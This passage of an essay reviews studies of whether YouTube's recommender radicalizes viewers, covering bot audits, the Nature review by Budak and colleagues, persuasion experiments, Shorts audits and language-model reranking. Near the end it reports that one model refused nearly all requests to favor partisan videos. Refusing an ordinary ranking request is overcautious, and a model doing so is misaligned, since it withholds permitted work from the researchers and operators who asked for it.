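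Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe a loop of this kind, in which what people watch affects what the recommender shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they watch next. They warn against treating behavior as preference. They find some evidence for each link in the loop, mostly of small effects that depend on context, but knew of no study of real users that had measured the whole loop. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* adds that companies train recommenders on behavior that earlier recommendations produced, so the loop affects the software as well as its users.

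This is hard to correct for because nobody can observe a preference directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before a company releases it, but concedes that there is no ground truth to check such estimates against. The 2024 experiment holds the viewing history constant, so the researchers can isolate what the recommender does next, but they can't show how the person came to have that history.

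The standard for "moderating" is also easy to meet when the comparison is with a heavy far-right viewer. A recommender that fills half of that viewer's suggestions with far-right videos is moderating if the viewer would have chosen more. The recommender Haroon and colleagues tested would also meet that standard. They trained their very-right bots only on very-right videos, and 48 percent of the first eight homepage suggestions were very right. The two studies could easily be describing the same software, which gives partisans a lot of partisan video but less than they already watch.

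The 32 centrist histories are the most relevant to the claim that YouTube radicalizes ordinary people, and they don't support it. But 32 is a small sample for detecting something rare. If rabbit holes were as common as in Brown's first sample (3 percent), we would expect about one among the 32 histories, and averaging the results could easily hide it.

### Which objections the extra tests answer

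Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran several further tests, most of them suggested by two anonymous reviewers. They repeated the experiment with far-left viewers and got similar results, so the pull toward the center is not limited to the right. They also had bots with the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribe to their three most visited channels, which changed the results little. This addresses the concern that bots get unusually mild recommendations because they have no subscriptions, though the test covered only subscriptions made during the experiment.

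The main analysis leaves out the roughly 20 percent of videos that had no partisan score. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with estimated scores, and again when they replaced the partisan score with a measure of how far channels present themselves as anti-establishment. The second result partly answers the concern that partisanship is a poor stand-in for extremism. When they used popularity instead, they found no consistent effect, which counts against the simple explanation that the bots moved to the center because YouTube was recommending popular videos.

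The study has other limits, and the researchers list most of them. The bots ran in early 2023, long after the 2019 changes, and the histories come only from desktop computers. As in the 2021 paper, the study scores every video by its channel. The bots also spent half as long as the real person on each video and on the pauses between videos, and they went through months of viewing in two or three days. The researchers doubt that the faster viewing changed YouTube's response but can't rule it out.

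### What YouTube shows people with no history

The experiment also can't show what YouTube recommends to a newcomer, because every bot began with 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied recommendations to newcomers during the French presidential campaign. Between January and April 2022, their bots opened YouTube's French news section about 12,000 times with no viewing history. Each bot picked a news video at random and let autoplay choose four more, while the researchers recorded the sidebar suggestions.

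Far-left and far-right channels dominated the recommended politicians' channels from the first step, while channels of the center and the moderate left and right hardly appeared. The exact counts are unreliable because the paper reports more far-left recommendations than it does for the whole category of creators that contains them. Autoplay maintained this imbalance but did little to increase it. "Far left" and "far right" here refer to a politician's party, so the categories differ from those in the 2021 and 2024 papers.

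These bots had no preferences, so a newcomer's taste can't explain what they were shown. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because a recommender can start newcomers on politicians from the extremes and still offer heavy partisans something milder than they would choose. So "moderating" describes the recommender's effect on particular viewers, not everything it shows.

The French audit also lacks a comparison, in its case with the supply of videos on YouTube. Of the 1,000 sources that YouTube recommended most, only five were channels of moderate left politicians and two were channels of centrists. But if politicians at the extremes post far more videos, a recommender that picked political videos at random would also show mostly them. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether YouTube was amplifying these politicians or reflecting what was on the site.

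## What do the findings say about the harm algorithms do?

Rothschild has used the YouTube research in a broader argument about social media. He was the corresponding author of *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review article in Nature. He and his four co-authors, including Watts, argue that journalists and public intellectuals exaggerate the damage that false and extremist content does. One of the exaggerations they quote is Tufekci's line about YouTube as a radicalizing instrument.

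### The argument in Nature

Budak and colleagues dispute three common beliefs: that people see a lot of this content, that algorithms are the main reason they see it, and that social media causes problems such as polarization.

They dispute the first belief by arguing that large numbers mean little unless they are compared with a total. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up only 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On YouTube, far-left and far-right channels together accounted for less than 0.5 percent of watch time from 2016 to 2019.

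A few people also do most of the viewing. The review states that 6.3 percent of YouTube users accounted for about 80 percent of exposure to extremist channels in late 2020. But in the published version of the study it cites, by Chen and colleagues, 0.6 percent of people accounted for 80 percent of the viewing time. The published figure supports the review's argument more strongly.

Budak and colleagues conclude that users' demand for extreme content matters more than algorithms. In their reading, recommenders on average push people toward moderate content and offer extreme content mostly to those who have looked for it. Besides the YouTube studies, they cite an experiment that replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. The algorithmic feeds had shown people more from like-minded sources but less from untrustworthy ones, and removing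 them had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Budak and colleagues also cite the shutdown of Parler, a far-right social network, after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Parler's users moved to similar sites, and overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably change.

One of their figures has the weakness they criticize in others. They write that only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist videos, but this is an average over all users, most of whom watch no such videos. More than half of the recommendations shown beside an extremist video led to alternative or extremist channels.

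Third, they argue that people mistake correlation for cause. The press described France's yellow vest protests as a product of Facebook, where the protesters organized, but France had street protests long before Facebook. Experiments that reduced Americans' use of Facebook didn't measurably change hostility between the parties, but they did reduce disagreement on issues, so the evidence on polarization is mixed.

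Budak and colleagues write that none of these findings show that algorithmic effects "do not, or cannot, exist", and they cite controlled experiments in which recommendations changed attitudes. They also acknowledge that feedback loops make it hard to separate the effect of demand from that of the algorithm, and that the problems may have been worse before YouTube made changes in 2019.

A small group of people does most of the viewing of extremist content, so Rothschild and his coauthors want platforms and researchers to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers. They also want platforms to be held accountable for tools that help extremists reach and profit from that audience, such as subscriptions and advertising. This is a demanding standard, because YouTube could fail it even without drawing new viewers to the content.

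They also recommend:

- reducing demand, including the sexist and racist attitudes that go with watching these channels, and discouraging politicians and news media from spreading falsehoods
- giving outside researchers more data, in secure facilities like those for confidential census records, and running experiments together with the platforms
- studying other countries, where they expect people to see more false and extreme content (in 2020, only 13 percent of the hours Facebook spent finding and handling false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States)

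### "Pulling you towards the center"

Rothschild was blunter when he spoke to Undark four months later. He said that a lot of harmful content does not come from an algorithm pushing it on people. "Actually, it's the exact opposite", he said, and added that the algorithm "kind of is pulling you towards the center". The Nature article uses the qualifiers "on average" and "tend to", and its concessions come soon after.

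The bot experiment supports his statement for heavy partisans, but not for everyone he might mean by "you", because the bots with centrist histories stayed about where they were. In France, Figeac and colleagues found that YouTube's suggestions tended to share the politics of the videos a bot had already watched, which looks more like matching a viewer's politics than shifting them.

Ribeiro, a co-author of the bot experiment, described the result more carefully on X, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown reported in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024). He wrote that someone who randomly followed the algorithm would "probably" consume less radical content than they typically do. The comparison is with the person's own habits, so the result doesn't apply to people who watch nothing radical.

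YouTube may also have recommended different videos to the bots than to the people they copied. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that Google collects data on visits to other sites that use its services, and that its privacy policy allows it to use these data to personalize recommendations. The bots copied only YouTube viewing. If a far-right viewer also reads far-right news sites, YouTube may have information about that person's politics that it didn't have for the bot.

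Rothschild told Undark that some people demand racist, degrading and violent material, and that they found it in books, films and radio before social media existed. He thinks journalists like to blame algorithms because algorithms, unlike human nature, seem fixable. He may be right about journalists, but we can't tell how much a recommender adds to this demand just from knowing that the demand is old.

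Undark also asked Rothschild how he would reassure readers who suspected a Microsoft employee of playing down the harm the industry's products do. He replied that his four co-authors were academics, that the article had gone through two and a half years of review, and that Microsoft Research does not review its researchers' work before they publish it. He also considered the subject "pretty far afoot" from Microsoft, although the company owns LinkedIn, which has its own recommender.

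The reply addresses censorship, but not subtler influences such as which questions a company's researchers choose to study. A more concrete limit on the review's independence is that its authors helped produce much of its evidence about YouTube. Rothschild and Watts worked on the 2021 paper, Watts on the 2024 experiment, and Nyhan on the browser-extension study with Chen.

### From watching to believing

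A recommender can change what people watch without changing what they think. Two large experiments measured both.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three of their four experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four recommendations. Some people got slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other. Others got balanced lists, with two of each. Everyone answered questions about the policy a week before and right afterward.

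When shown slanted lists instead of balanced ones, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Random picking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, because the slanted lists contained more videos from one side. Participants chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking at random.

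The lists influenced participants' choices at least as much as their tastes did, which is some evidence against the claim that demand matters more than algorithms. This is partly because participants could choose only from the list, whereas people on YouTube can also search, subscribe or follow a link from another site.

Attitudes hardly moved in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The opening video also had a small effect on moderates, so the experiments could detect persuasion when it happened.

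The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea directly by assigning people fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same. In all, 8,883 people took part in the four experiments.

*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's CSSLab, where some of the researchers work, describes the effects on viewing as limited too, but the paper reports clear changes in viewing.

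Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. That is long for a persuasion experiment, but Caleb Cain watched for years. The average effect can also be small even if a few susceptible people are strongly affected. If slanted lists moved one person in a hundred by 0.5, half the scale, and nobody else, the average would change by only 0.005, far too little for these experiments to detect.

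Another limit is that Liu and colleagues avoided white nationalism and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons and tested ordinary policy disagreements instead. They also didn't tailor recommendations to each person's viewing history, whereas YouTube does.

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024), Yu, Haroon and colleagues ran a longer experiment on YouTube itself. They recruited frequent users to install a browser extension for a month, and analyzed the results for 1,188 of them. For one group, the extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in the background for two weeks, one every ten minutes, to make YouTube recommend more news. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group used YouTube as usual.

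In the first group, news rose from 8 to 16 percent of recommendations and from 4.5 to 19 percent of videos watched. The banner had no measurable effect. In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 9 percent of the first group's viewing. These results are good evidence that a recommender can change what people watch even when they haven't asked for anything different. Yu and colleagues also found that recommendations predicted the next day's viewing more strongly than viewing predicted the next day's recommendations.

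The extra news had no measurable effect on people's political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs or their hostility toward the other party. Viewing of radical and conspiratorial channels didn't change either. But showing people balanced news is a poor test of whether extreme videos radicalize them, and two weeks is still a short time.

Matthias Becker, in *Algorithms Shift Polarization*, describes a study in *Science* that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. The reordering shifted their political attitudes by as much as several years of the polarization trend in US surveys. The null results for video therefore don't show that ranking never affects attitudes.

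### The critics

Most critics of the Nature review are concerned with misinformation in general, and only some of their objections apply to recommenders. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, a comment in the same issue of Nature, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) argued that fighting misinformation is urgent and that false information can increase polarization and undermine trust in elections. Rothschild told Undark that he didn't necessarily think the comment was wrong, but "I don't see who they're yelling at". He said that he and his co-authors want to fight misinformation where it is concentrated, and that the two sides were talking past each other.

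That reply understates the disagreement. Ecker, Tay and colleagues argued in a longer article that December, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), that misinformation is fairly common under "reasonably inclusive definitions" and affects important beliefs and behavior. If they are right, a policy aimed at extreme pockets would miss much of the problem.

Estimates of exposure depend heavily on how misinformation is defined. In *Misinformed about misinformation*, an essay in a Harvard journal, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) object that Budak and colleagues found little exposure because they measured only clickbait from unreliable sources. This misdescribes the article, which reviews other people's studies rather than measuring exposure itself. But several of those studies counted visits to sites listed as untrustworthy, so a broader definition would give higher numbers.

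In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Jennifer Allen and David Rand report their own finding that misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination, much of it from reputable outlets, increased vaccine hesitancy almost 50 times as much as content that fact-checkers had flagged as false.

A broader definition could considerably raise the estimate of harmful viewing on YouTube, though news of every kind made up only 11 percent of viewing in the 2021 paper. But a higher estimate would not show whether the recommender caused that viewing. On that question, Pasquetto and colleagues are closer to Rothschild than their criticism suggests. They call algorithms a big part of the problem, but they also warn against blaming technology alone and note that users often seek out misinformation.

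J.M. Berger (2024), who studies extremism at the Middlebury Institute, called the review's main conclusions "incomplete or misleading". He was angrier at the newsletter Platformer for suggesting that the misinformation panic might be over. Berger argued that counting views misses how falsehoods spread, because politicians and television hosts are heavy users of social media. If one of them repeats a false post on air, far more people may hear the claim than viewed the post.

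Budak and colleagues also blame politicians and television for spreading falsehoods, but they write that false claims often start with politicians, while Berger thinks many start online. If Berger is right, online falsehoods could have a large effect on public opinion even if average exposure to them is low. The YouTube studies can't settle this because they follow individual viewers but don't record what those viewers later say to an audience.

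### Do viewers lead, or do creators?

Contrasting audience demand with algorithms leaves out the people who make the videos. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) studied whether creators follow their audiences or lead them. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking, for instance, whether respondents would support a group that sometimes used violence for their cause. They also obtained the participants' YouTube histories for the intervening year. After dropping people with few recorded videos, they compared 52 who had become much more extreme with 286 who had not.

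The videos watched by the more extreme group contained 7 percent more angry language and 13 percent more grievance language. Channels that this group watched unusually heavily had 40 percent more angry language than the comparison channels. But 70 percent of those channels were news channels, including CNN and Fox, compared with 34 percent of the comparison channels, so part of the gap may be the difference between news and entertainment.

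Chandio and Nithyanand tested whether creators lead their audiences or follow them. They checked whether past changes in what creators produced helped predict what people watched, beyond what past viewing already predicted, and then ran the same test in the other direction. In the more extreme group, production predicted viewing for anger, power and references to outsiders, three of the six language measures. Viewing predicted production only for anger. They conclude that creators mostly lead, but that for anger, creators and audiences influence each other.

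This is weak evidence. The researchers ran 24 such tests and for each one reported the time lag with the lowest p-value, which makes chance findings more likely. They also say the method can't establish causality, since a war or an election could change what creators make a few days before it changes what people watch. The possibility still matters for Rothschild's argument, because if creators shape what their audiences want, then YouTube's creators and its payments to them partly produce the demand.

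### Other recommenders

The moderating effect in the 2024 experiment was measured on one version of YouTube's software. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if a language model reordered YouTube's sidebar recommendations, using lists recorded by bots that had replayed real people's viewing histories. For each list, the model received summaries of the 30 suggested videos and of the last ten videos watched.

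One prompt asked only for personalization. The other also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and political views, and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down the list. For viewers who mostly watched conservative videos, the table gives the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video on the same list. Chance would produce a value of 0.50, and YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

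| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization only | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| With added instructions | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

With personalization alone, two of the three models moved such videos up the list, most strongly for people who already watched them. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, possibly because of built-in safeguards, since it also refused nearly all requests to favor partisan videos explicitly. A simpler method that ranked videos by their similarity to the viewing history, without a language model, scored 0.68. The problem therefore seems to come from matching people's histories closely, with or without a language model.

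With the added instructions, the lists lost most of their improvement in relevance but were still at least as relevant as YouTube's by the researchers' measures. The weakest part of the study is its labeling of conspiratorial or extreme videos. Human judges who checked a sample agreed with only 62 percent of the software's flags. The study also didn't test the reordered lists on viewers, so it measures what a recommender would offer, not what people would choose.

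Even so, the experiment qualifies the claim that demand matters more than algorithms. The viewing histories and the available videos were the same in every condition, and the ranking instructions alone determined whether extreme videos appeared near the top. A company can therefore make extreme videos more or less prominent without any change in what its users want.

Other platforms' algorithms may already have a less moderating effect. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that an engagement-based algorithm on Bluesky amplified moral and emotional posts and posts that favored people's own group. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. If so, people's reactions are a poor guide to what they want to see, and a feed based on them isn't simply meeting demand.

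Rothschild told Undark that YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram's Reels are a very different experience from longer videos, and that researchers should keep monitoring the short formats. Shorts are brief vertical videos that a viewer swipes through, so the recommender picks nearly everything after the first one. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. The recommendations drifted toward unrelated entertainment, and their relevance dropped sharply after the first step. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) also found drift away from the starting topics, and results differed between political and general topics.

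These audits found a drift toward entertainment, which is the opposite of a political rabbit hole, but they tracked topics and emotions and did not measure extremism. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that Shorts moved to high-engagement videos earlier and more strongly than regular YouTube did. The paper calls the Shorts algorithm "much more dangerous", which goes beyond its evidence, because a popular video can be harmless.

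Most studies of exposure also lack data from mobile browsers and apps, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge, and both PNAS papers used desktop viewing records. An audit of Shorts can show what the software recommends to a bot, but not how much political video people watch on their phones or how they reach it.
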